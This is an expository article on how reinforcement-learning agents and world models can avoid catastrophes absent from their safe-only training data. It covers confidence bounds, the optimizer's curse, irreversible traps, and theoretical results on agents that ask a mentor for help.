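# Learning World Models of Catastrophes an Agent Must Never Experience

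## The problem: learning about a danger from data that contains none

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next, given its situation and its action. Robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs use such models to compare possible actions before taking one. A world model learns from recorded experience, so it predicts accidents poorly when the record contains none, and the worst accidents are too harmful to cause on purpose just to record them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, robotics and formal verification have proposed several ways for an agent to avoid a catastrophe it has never met, all of which use knowledge from outside the agent's own safe experience. Elementary statistics and the way planning works explain why they need it.

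### Agents, world models and rollouts

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from reward, describes the world as a set of states. In a state s the agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the total reward the agent earns on average by following it, with later rewards usually counting for less. The agent does not know T, the transition model, and has to estimate it.

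An engineer trains a world model on a record of transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the state s′ that followed. The engineer picks a family of functions T_θ, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. According to *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing faulty world models, the typical way to choose θ is maximum likelihood, which makes the recorded transitions as probable as possible by maximising the sum of log T_θ(s′ | s, a) over all of them. Most real agents never see the full state. A car's cameras, for example, miss whatever stands behind a parked van. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety literature, therefore defines the model over an internal summary of what the agent has seen and done so far.

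A world model can also take its own predictions as input. Given the present state and a series of actions, it predicts one state after another, producing a sequence called a rollout. A planner generates rollouts for many candidate series of actions, scores each by its predicted reward, carries out the first action of the best series and starts again. The driving system in *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this ten times a second. Each time, it runs two rounds, rolling out 135 candidates 1.6 seconds into the future in each, and then executes the first action of a weighted average of the best 16. Other agents use rollouts to train a policy. They may stop using the model once deployed, but the policy can keep the model's mistakes.

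### Catastrophes, hazards and doomed states

A catastrophe is an irreversible outcome, or one that is unacceptable even once, including during training. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) defined a catastrophic action as one that a human supervisor deems unacceptable under any circumstances. In their example, a car may drive too slowly while it is learning, but it may not hit a pedestrian even once.

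A hazard is a feature of the environment that can lead to a catastrophe. For a delivery robot in an office building, an open stairwell is a hazard, and a fall onto somebody below is the catastrophe. A doomed state usually comes between the two, when the catastrophe has not happened yet but no available action can prevent it. The robot enters this state when its front wheels pass the top step. Some doomed states begin long before the catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues point out that in the video game Pong, a player about to lose a point often cannot save it, because the critical error came hundreds of frames earlier.

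Doomed states make accident-free recordings hard to interpret, because a recording that stops just before an accident can show a robot moving normally. They are also a problem for planners with short horizons. Qu and colleagues plan 1.6 seconds ahead and note that the consequences of an action such as entering an intersection often come later than that, so they add an estimate, also learned from data, of everything after the horizon.

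Careful operation produces safe-only data, meaning training data that contains no catastrophe. Logs of competent driving, for example, contain few mistakes, and nobody can go out on public roads and collect the missing ones. Safe-only data can leave the agent ignorant of a danger in two ways, which call for different remedies. The agent may have tried an action many times without harm, or it may never have tried the action at all.

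### An action tried many times without harm

Suppose the robot has passed a certain fire door at full speed 1,000 times and nobody has ever stepped out. If each pass has the same independent chance p of a collision, the probability of n clean passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and for n = 1,000 it gives 0.3%.

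Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the absence of a side effect among the patients studied does not mean that the drug never causes it. The article also warns that the rule can make an unobserved harm look more frequent than it is. The true risk may well be zero, and 0.3% is only the largest value reasonably consistent with the data.

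But 0.3% is a large risk for an agent that repeats the task many times. If p is 0.3%, the chance of at least one collision in the next 1,000 passes is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. This follows from how the bound was chosen. It is the value of p at which any 1,000 passes, past or future, have a 5% chance of containing no collision.

The 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a single estimate instead of a bound. He assumed that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start, updated on n clean tries, and took the average of p under the updated distribution. The result is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.1% after 1,000 clean tries. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used the corresponding probability that the next try succeeds, (n + 1)/(n + 2), to ask how far anyone should trust a method of building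 software that has worked every time so far. They also found that if a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge should give even odds that it will run for another t₀. Laplace's assumption gives nearly the same odds, since after 1,000 clean tries the probability that the next 1,000 will also be clean is 1,001/2,001.

More data of the same kind helps, but slowly. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how slowly for self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. The aviation standard that Littlewood and Strigini considered is far stricter, allowing less than one catastrophic failure condition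 per billion hours of operation. An observer who starts from ignorance and wants even odds of a billion further hours without failure must first watch a billion failure-free hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Shorter tests suffice only for someone who was already nearly convinced. If the test lasts 1,000 hours and the target is a million hours without failure, the observer must in effect believe the system will meet that target before the test begins.

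Faster computers have eased this somewhat. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged their basic message still valid after two decades. They wrote that engineers can now simulate enormous amounts of testing, but must then ask whether the simulated tests are trustworthy.

Testing for a catastrophe is also difficult because each trial could cause one. Showing by trial that the risk is below p takes about 3/p trials without a catastrophe. If the risk is exactly p, that many trials have a 95% chance of causing at least one. The calculation also assumes that all trials are alike. A thousand safe passes on the night shift don't limit how high the risk could be at lunchtime, when people use the door.

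### An action never tried

For the stairwell, n is zero, so the rule of three gives no bound. Laplace's formula gives 1/2, which only reflects its starting assumption. A trained network will seldom return 1/2, because its output depends on parameters fitted to other transitions.

Maximum likelihood maximises a sum with one term for each recorded transition. If no robot has ever driven onto the stairs, no term involves that action, so a model's predictions there don't affect the sum. Suppose two models agree about every corridor, but one predicts that the floor continues across the stairwell and the other predicts a drop. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between them after seeing the data equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data. Both models give the data the same probability, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the odds stay the same however many trips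 along the corridors are recorded.

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about actions. Suppose the record contains only one action for each context x, the demonstrator's action π(x). Then for any predictor f(x, a) of success or failure, the predictor h(x) = f(x, π(x)) ignores the action but gives the same answer as f on every recorded example, so it fits the data equally well. A model can therefore fit the data perfectly and still predict the same consequences for swerving and going straight.

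Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the result has limits, since a trained network will not necessarily learn the predictor that ignores actions. Networks share parameters across situations, so related contexts may still support a good prediction for an action that nobody took. Experiments on robot world models have had mixed results. *MiraBench* (2026) documents a model that predicted a clean lift of a milk carton where the real attempt failed, while *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports realistic failures from a model whose fine-tuning data contained only successes.

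On average, a world model makes more errors where its training data are sparse. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated in rarely visited regions, although the predicted images remained visually coherent. Given a maze whose layout is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, such a model can put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze. The image looks plausible, but a planner that relies on it will steer the agent into a wall.

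### How a zero cancels a large loss

A rational planner compares actions by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's probability times its value. Suppose passing the fire door safely at full speed gains 1 unit, a collision loses L units, and slowing down gains 0. If the probability of a collision is p, the expected utility of full speed is (1 − p) − pL. After 1,000 passes without a collision, the three estimates of p lead to very different choices.

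| Estimate of p | Expected utility if L = 1,000 | Expected utility if L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency: 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Laplace: 1/1,002 | +0.001 | −997 |
| Rule-of-three bound: 0.003 | −2 | −2,999 |

The raw frequency is 0 out of 1,000, so the loss L is multiplied by zero, and raising L to a billion or any other finite number doesn't change that row. Maximum likelihood with a free parameter for this outcome estimates its probability as exactly the raw frequency.

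The design of a world model can also rule out a danger. Some models keep only the information that helps predict reward, and Wang and colleagues observe that two histories can look the same for that purpose but differ in something the agent needs to know to choose a safe action. For example, a model that tracks delivery times may have no variable for a person behind a door. Leaving out that variable has the same effect as giving the danger a probability of zero, but is harder to notice.

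An agent that gives a hazard a probability of zero cannot learn about it later, even from a near miss. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by how well it fits the new evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Statisticians therefore advise against giving any possible event a probability of zero, a principle called Cromwell's rule.

Assigning every untried action a positive probability of catastrophe causes the opposite problem. If each gets Laplace's 1/2 and the loss L is a million, each has an expected utility of about −500,000. Harmless actions score as badly as deadly ones, so the agent never does anything new. To tell them apart, it needs information that its record does not contain.

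### Why planning finds the errors

A model's mistakes don't average out when a planner uses it to choose actions, because the planner searches for the highest-scoring action instead of sampling at random. An action can score high because it is good or because the model overestimates it.

Qu and colleagues give a short formal version of this argument, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Write J(a) for the score that the model predicts for a candidate a, J*(a) for the score it would really earn on average, and e(a) = J(a) − J*(a) for the model's error. The planner picks â, the candidate with the highest J. The best candidate in reality is a*. Since the planner preferred â, it must be that J*(â) + e(â) ≥ J*(a*) + e(a*). Rearranging gives

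J*(a*) − J*(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a*).

The left side is the regret, which is how much worse the agent did than a reference choice, here the best candidate, would have done. Suppose the model is fair, meaning that its error at any candidate fixed in advance averages zero. Then e(a*) averages zero, so the error at the planner's choice averages at least as much as the regret, which is never negative. Even a fair model therefore tends to overrate whatever the planner selects. For example, if 100 candidates are all truly worth 10 and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score averages about 12.5, but the chosen candidate is still worth only 10.

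Missing a hazard is much worse than predicting one that isn't there. If the model wrongly predicts a fall in a safe corridor, the robot takes another route and loses a minute. But if it wrongly predicts floor across the stairwell, the planner will choose that route as a shortcut, and the robot will fall.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows mathematically how general the difficulty is. It defines a model as exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. If policies may change their behaviour from one time step to the next, then every model that ranks some policies above others, and whose ranking differs from the true one, is exploitable. Essentially the same result holds for other large sets of policies. The theorem does not measure how much is lost, but the paper also derives a horizon within which any reversal stays below a chosen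 size.

Short horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) finds only small differences between predicted and actual returns for a simulated two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upright, across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The suggested reasons are the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step. Both help less when a catastrophe is possible. Replanning can correct the pendulum's last plan because the pendulum can always swing again, but it comes too late once an agent is in a doomed state. A shorter horizon also leaves more doomed states just beyond the range of the agent's predictions.

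### Penalties before the first catastrophe

Attaching an enormous negative reward to the catastrophe has no effect on an agent that learns purely from experience, without a world model, until the catastrophe happens. Suppose two training runs differ only in the penalty, which is ten in one and a billion in the other. As long as neither agent has an accident, neither receives the penalty, so their records are identical and they learn the same things. Saunders and colleagues make the general point that, without prior knowledge, such an agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. In their experiments, agents that nobody blocked never stopped causing catastrophes, even after being penalized for them.

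A designer can write the penalty for a catastrophe into the scoring rule in advance, but an agent with a world model still has to predict which actions lead to the catastrophe. The agent multiplies the penalty by the probability it predicts, so the penalty has no effect if that probability is zero. The planner of Qu and colleagues subtracts a collision penalty large enough that a collision predicted with certainty from the first step would cancel about the whole return of a good manoeuvre. The penalty can affect the planner's choices because the training data include collisions, which weaker drivers and scripted disturbances caused in a simulator.

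### What safe experience might still teach

Saunders and colleagues closed their 2017 paper by suggesting that an agent with a world model might learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them, by exploring the safe parts of its environment and building a good model there. They compared this to how chemists avoid exposure to certain substances even if no human has ever been exposed to them. The paper mentions the idea only briefly, in a list of future directions, and none of its experiments test it.

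A chemist can judge an unfamiliar compound because it shares structure with familiar ones and follows the same laws of reaction. Similarly, a robot that has watched boxes slide off tables could predict its own fall down a stairwell, provided its model treats boxes and robots as bodies under the same gravity. The model combines what the robot has learned from safe experience to predict an event the robot has never experienced. This method fails when safe experience lacks the information needed for the prediction. For example, if a rotten floorboard looks exactly like a sound one, a robot can't predict that it will break, however many sound boards the robot has crossed.

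The chemist also learns from harm that others have suffered. Toxicology draws on poisonings, animal tests and a long record of substances that turned out to be harmful. Even if no one has touched a new compound, related compounds have already hurt people or animals. An agent that has only its own safe record starts with much less information, and the proposals for helping it differ mainly in where they get what is missing.

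A mentor, meaning a human or a trusted policy that the agent can ask, can choose or demonstrate an action in situations the agent has not experienced. A prior can assign probability to hazards before any data arrive, so that the agent does not treat untried actions as safe by default. A hand-written model of the hazard lets a program work out in advance which actions could lead to a violation. An overseer can watch the agent and stop a dangerous action before it takes effect. The routes that careful people avoid in demonstrations hint at where the hazards are. A simulator lets the agent experience the accident without hurting anyone. Related data from other tasks, other machines or the web may include examples of the same kind of accident.

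## Theory: why trial and error is not enough, and what a mentor adds

Learning theorists use a small example to study untried actions. An agent has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to a state where every later reward is 1, the other to a state where every later reward is 0, and nothing the agent can observe beforehand distinguishes them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits it to a 2005 book by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

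### Heaven or Hell

Suppose the agent picks the first of two actions with probability q and then stays in the resulting state for T steps. If the first action leads to hell, the agent's expected regret against a policy that knows the environment is qT. If the second action does, the regret is (1 − q)T. Whatever q is, at least one of these is T/2 or more. The agent knows which action leads to hell after its first step, but it cannot undo that step.

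Theorists call a class of environments learnable if some algorithm has sublinear regret in all of them, meaning that its average regret per step falls toward zero. The class that contains only the two versions of Heaven or Hell is not learnable, because no algorithm has sublinear regret in both. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that if any policy converges to the best average reward in every environment of a class, then a Bayesian policy that weighs all of those environments does so too. So if the Bayesian policy fails in any environment of the class, every other policy also fails in at least one.

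*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version closer to the robot and the stairwell. The agent gets a reward of 1 per step while it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it moves to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. Kosoy calls the bad state a trap, which is any state that makes regret grow in proportion to time after the agent reaches it. A doomed state is a trap if the catastrophe that follows permanently ends the agent's reward.

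### Assumptions that rule out traps

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent can recover from any error. In episodic learning, the agent returns to its starting state after each attempt. Other work assumes ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use a related condition called recoverability. It compares an agent that always follows the best policy with one that follows the worst policy for a while before switching to the best, and requires the difference between them to vanish in the long run. Under this condition, which they call unavoidable, they prove sublinear regret for Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then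 draws again.

These assumptions are realistic in a simulator, but not in the office building. A technician can put the robot back at the top of the stairs, but cannot undo the harm to the person it landed on.

Some theorists allow traps but redefine regret. They compare the agent with the best policy starting from its current situation, so earlier errors no longer count. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell then counts as a success, because all of its remaining actions are equally good. According to Kosoy, algorithms designed to do well by such a standard in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) lowers the standard more openly. Where early mistakes are permanent, it looks for policies that are optimal only in a worst-case sense, and it distinguishes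 traps from actions that cause a temporary loss.

A third group gives the agent safety knowledge in advance. If the agent knows exactly which actions are forbidden, it has nothing left to learn about safety. If it knows one safe policy, it can fall back on that policy while it explores. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from a set of states and actions known to be safe and assumes that safety varies smoothly between nearby states. The agent can then work out which unvisited neighbours are safe and extend the set step by step. This is sensible for a robot on sloping ground, where the gradient at one spot is a good predictor of the gradient a metre away, but less helpful at a stairwell, where the floor ends abruptly.

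### Exploring while keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, allow for traps and require the agent to remain able to return home. Their example is a person learning to fly a model helicopter, who at first keeps it low enough to land safely if the engine is switched off. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if, when somebody recalls the agent at a random time, some return policy brings it home with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

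Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel replace δ-safety with a stricter condition that a computer can check. The agent plans in the average of all the environments it considers possible, with a penalty on each action that grows with its uncertainty about the outcome. Every policy that meets the stricter condition is δ-safe, but the agent may reject some δ-safe policies. In simulation, the method explored grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

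The penalty is necessary because an average of several environments can hide a trap that exists in one of them. Suppose a door is either permanently locked or permanently open, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each push opens the door half the time, so a robot behind it would eventually get out if it kept pushing. In reality, the robot has a 50% chance of being trapped forever. Moldovan and Abbeel give a formal counterexample of this kind, and another in which every possible environment has a way back but the agent doesn't know which way is right.

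Their method needs beliefs that connect one place with another, so that the agent can learn about an action before trying it. They write that this is critical for safety. These connections come from the prior, and there are none in Heaven or Hell.

### Why curiosity kills

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens when an agent explores enough to learn any environment and the environment has traps. It studies asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent to eventually act about as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. Even an agent in a trap can satisfy this, so the standard is much lower than sublinear regret against a policy that avoided the trap. But the agent must meet it in every environment that a computer could simulate.

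Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. Their paper's title refers to the case where the event is the agent's own destruction. They describe an agent that can no longer destroy itself as incapacitated rather than safe, because an agent with ordinary abilities in the real world, such as an autopilot, can always destroy itself by acting badly.

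The proof starts from an agent that stops trying some course of action after n attempts. Some computable environment has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but attempt n + 1 would bring maximal reward forever. The agent's observations are the same in both environments, so it would stop there too and never get the reward. An asymptotically optimal agent cannot miss that reward, so it must keep trying every course of action forever. If one of these has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent on each attempt, the chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. The argument assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one would have no reason to keep exploring.

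One author remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing a great opportunity.

The theorem covers Thompson sampling, which learns well in recoverable environments, so an agent that uses it in other environments ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem does not cover agents that give up the guarantee. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, may at some point decide that exploring is no longer worth the risk, and so may never find out what it missed. Cohen and colleagues think the decision to stop exploring is reasonable.

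They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee sometimes lets the mentor choose the next actions, and otherwise maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. It defers more often when it expects to learn a lot about the environment or the mentor. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. In a small simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

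The mentor could instead watch and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this the better arrangement if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because it interferes less with the agent. But people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are complicated and would never occur to them. A mentor is unlikely to stumble into one of these while acting, but might not recognise it when an agent begins it.

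### Average regret and total risk

Mentee's guarantee applies only in the distant future and doesn't limit what goes wrong before then. Sublinear regret is a stronger guarantee, but it is still too weak for catastrophes because it limits only the average regret per step. An agent with a 1% risk of catastrophe at each of 10,000 steps has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of surviving them all (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

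A falling risk may not be enough to keep the agent safe either. Suppose the risk at step t is 1% divided by the square root of t. The average risk per step tends to zero, and over a million steps it is only 0.002%. But the risks add up to about 20, so the chance of surviving all million steps is about e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion. In an ordinary learning problem, this agent would be a success because nearly all of its steps go well.

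To survive 10,000 steps with a probability of 99%, an agent can take a risk of only about one in a million at each step. For a million steps, the limit is about one in a hundred million. Theorists call the corresponding goal subconstant regret, meaning that the total regret over the whole task must tend to zero as the task gets longer. The goal compares different tasks, each with its own settings, since the risk an agent has already run can't decrease during a task. An agent preparing for a longer task has to be more careful at every step, including the first.

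### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built a model around this goal. At each step t the agent observes an input xₜ, such as its camera image and position, and either picks an action yₜ or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. By the chain rule of probability, the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through the whole task. Writing πᵐ(x) for the mentor's action at input x, they define regret as

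∏ μₜ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ),

where both products run over all T steps. This is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's, on the same inputs. They want it to tend to zero while the number of questions grows more slowly than T, so that the agent eventually works almost alone.

The agent never sees a payoff. Plaut and colleagues consider this realistic, since people can observe whether an accident happened but not how probable it was. The agent gets all its information from the mentor's answers, so it learns only how the mentor acts and does not need a world model of the catastrophe.

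An answer about one input is useless for other inputs unless something connects them. Plaut and colleagues call their connecting assumption local generalization. For some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The first term is the chance of survival at x with the mentor's action for x, and the second is the chance of survival at x with the mentor's action for x′. The formula limits the harm of reusing the mentor's action from a similar situation. If the robot asked for help one centimetre from where it now stands and L is 0.2 per metre, repeating the mentor's earlier action lowers the chance of survival by at most 0.2 percentage points. The distance need not be physical, since x can be any numerical description of the agent's situation.

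Without some assumption of this sort, a single wrong action could make catastrophe certain, however similar the agent's situation is to one it has asked about. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent then cannot achieve subconstant regret with a sublinear number of questions, even when the mentor follows a simple kind of rule.

### When rare questions are not enough

Local generalization alone isn't enough. For any algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions, worst-case regret tends to 1, the maximum, as the task gets longer. In the worst case, then, the agent almost certainly doesn't survive a long task that the mentor is certain to survive.

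To prove this, Plaut and colleagues draw inputs evenly from the line between 0 and 1 and cut the line into many equal sections. Each section has one safe action out of two, and knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about the next. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where local generalization limits how dangerous it can be. With more sections, the agent needs to ask more questions, but each wrong action does less harm. They choose a number of sections much larger than the number of questions and much smaller than the number of steps.

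For example, suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. But the questions reach at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest, the agent has to guess and is wrong about half the time, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

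This worst case is strange because the mentor's correct action flips at random thousands of times along the line, so no rule could summarise it. Real mentors presumably follow a simpler pattern, such as slowing down within two metres of a door.

### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

For their positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or it must have a finite VC dimension and the inputs must be smooth. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent choosing the inputs one by one can force on the best possible learner. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of answers. Inputs are smooth if none comes from a distribution too concentrated in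 a small region.

The rule about slowing near a door shows why there are two versions. If the robot doesn't know the distance at which the mentor slows down, the candidate rules have a VC dimension of only 1, because no rule slows down at the farther of two distances but not at the nearer one. But their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can always pick a distance between the farthest one where the mentor is known to go slow and the nearest one where the mentor is known to go fast, and make the robot wrong again. Smooth inputs prevent the opponent from choosing distances that precisely.

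The algorithm has two parts. The first keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently. At other times it draws a candidate at random according to the weights and proposes its action. This limits how often the agent is wrong. The second part looks back at the inputs on which the agent asked the mentor because they were unfamiliar, and finds the nearest one where the mentor took the action now proposed. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor again. By local generalization, this limits how bad any one error can be.

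The number of errors still grows with the length of the task, T, but the regret from each error shrinks faster. If n numbers describe each input, there are about T^(1/(2n+1)) errors, and each adds at most about L·T^(−2/(2n+1)) regret, ignoring logarithms and constant factors. The total regret is therefore at most about L·T^(−1/(2n+1)), which tends to zero as T grows. The number of questions stays sublinear in T.

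### From survival to reward

A robot that can stay on its charger can easily avoid catastrophe. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent can also earn high reward when some actions are irreversible and it has only one attempt, with no resets. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues show that it can, in environments with infinitely many states. They measure regret by comparing the rewards the agent and the mentor earn on separate runs from the same start. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is almost T.

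The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. It starts with an ordinary learner that receives the mentor's answer after every step, in a setting where mistakes have no lasting effects. In the first reduction, the agent asks the mentor at only about k random steps, and the learner trains on just those steps. With fewer answers, the learner makes up to about T/k times as many mistakes.

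The second reduction adds the check for unfamiliar states, so each mistake does little harm and the total risk is small. It works for any suitable learner, whereas the earlier paper analysed one particular algorithm.

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. Because the agent never sees payoffs, its behaviour cannot depend on them, and the guarantee from the second step holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that measure how likely the agent is to end up in different states from the mentor. A small total risk then means that the agent and the mentor are likely to reach similar states. If they do diverge, the agent can lose at most about T in reward, so its expected regret is at most T + 1 times the total risk.

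Suppose one number describes the state and the task has 100 million steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading it astray, so the total risk is at most about 1%. The expected regret is about a million out of a possible 100 million, and the agent asks the mentor roughly a million questions.

### Doing better than the mentor

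Plaut and colleagues' agents learn to perform about as well as their mentor. Kosoy had earlier shown that an agent can outperform its mentor under narrower conditions. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let a mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor, choose the action at any step. The mentor must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability. In an environment where every action is safe, a mentor who acts at random meets these requirements, although it may earn poor rewards.

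The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how a world with finitely many states works and how the mentor behaves in it. From time to time, the agent draws one hypothesis according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action in the current state under every hypothesis it has not discarded. If so, the action is safe under all of them, because the mentor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the action might lead into a trap, and the agent delegates the step to the mentor. The agent learns from each delegated step and drops hypotheses that have become very improbable.

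The agent gets its safety from the mentor and its skill mostly from its own world model. For an agent that looks about H steps ahead, the bound on total regret, measured against the best policy, grows like H^(3/4), and the bound on the number of delegations grows like H^(1/4). Both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses N, roughly as N^(3/2), which matters because a realistic list of hypotheses would be enormous. The theorem doesn't apply if the true world is not on the list.

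| Work | Environment | Mentor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Any computable environment | Trusted to explore safely | Matches or beats the mentor in the limit |
| Kosoy | Finite states, finite list of hypotheses | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | Approaches the best policy |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Inputs with a measure of similarity | Follows a policy from a known, learnable class | Extra risk of catastrophe tends to zero |
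| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Infinitely many states, irreversible actions | Follows a policy from a known, learnable class | Average reward approaches the mentor's |

### How safe and how quick the mentor must be

Low regret relative to a dangerous mentor does little to ensure safety. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident at each step, its chance of completing 10 million steps without one is about 1 in 22,000, and an agent that does equally badly has no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to automate a task that nobody can perform with almost no risk.

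A mentor who is safe when working alone may also be less safe when taking over partway through a task. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent that combines a mentor with pessimism, and they note that each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies. For example, a driving instructor who never skids may not know how to recover from a skid that the student started.

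All of these models assume that the environment doesn't change while the agent waits for an answer, but a car keeps moving. If its planner chooses ten actions a second, a human has a tenth of a second to reply. The agent would have to ask before it reaches a doomed state, when the situation may still look ordinary. Kosoy's proof covers this in principle, since the agent delegates any step that might lead into a trap, but only for hypotheses already on its list. An agent that asks when its input looks unfamiliar has no such list from which to predict traps.

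### Whether similar situations are equally dangerous

Local generalization fails if danger changes abruptly between situations that look alike. Plaut and colleagues compare X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm. The risk of cancer is probably about the same for both, but if it jumped between those sizes, a description that recorded only size would put two very different cases close together. As they point out, a better description would place the cases further apart, but somebody has to know about the jump to build that description.

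A large L can represent a steep change. If one centimetre separates a safe position from certain death, L is 100 per metre. To keep the risk of a borrowed action below 1%, the agent then needs an earlier answer from a position within a tenth of a millimetre. The distance between the rotten floorboard and a sound one that looks identical is zero, so no value of L is large enough to represent the difference in risk.

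The agent doesn't have to know L or construct the description, but it does need exact distances to its earlier questions. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector for out-of-distribution inputs, which they call a major open problem. If a detector treats a new hazard as familiar, the agent won't ask for help when it should, and the theorem doesn't limit the resulting damage.

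### How many questions it takes

The number of questions also depends heavily on n, the number of values that describe a state. In the 2025 result, the share of steps on which the agent asks falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. If we ignore constants, that share reaches one in ten after 10^(2n+2) steps.

| Numbers describing the state | Steps until the agent asks one time in ten | Time at ten steps per second |
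|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 28 hours |
| 5 | 10¹² | about 3,000 years |
| 10 | 10²² | about 30 trillion years |

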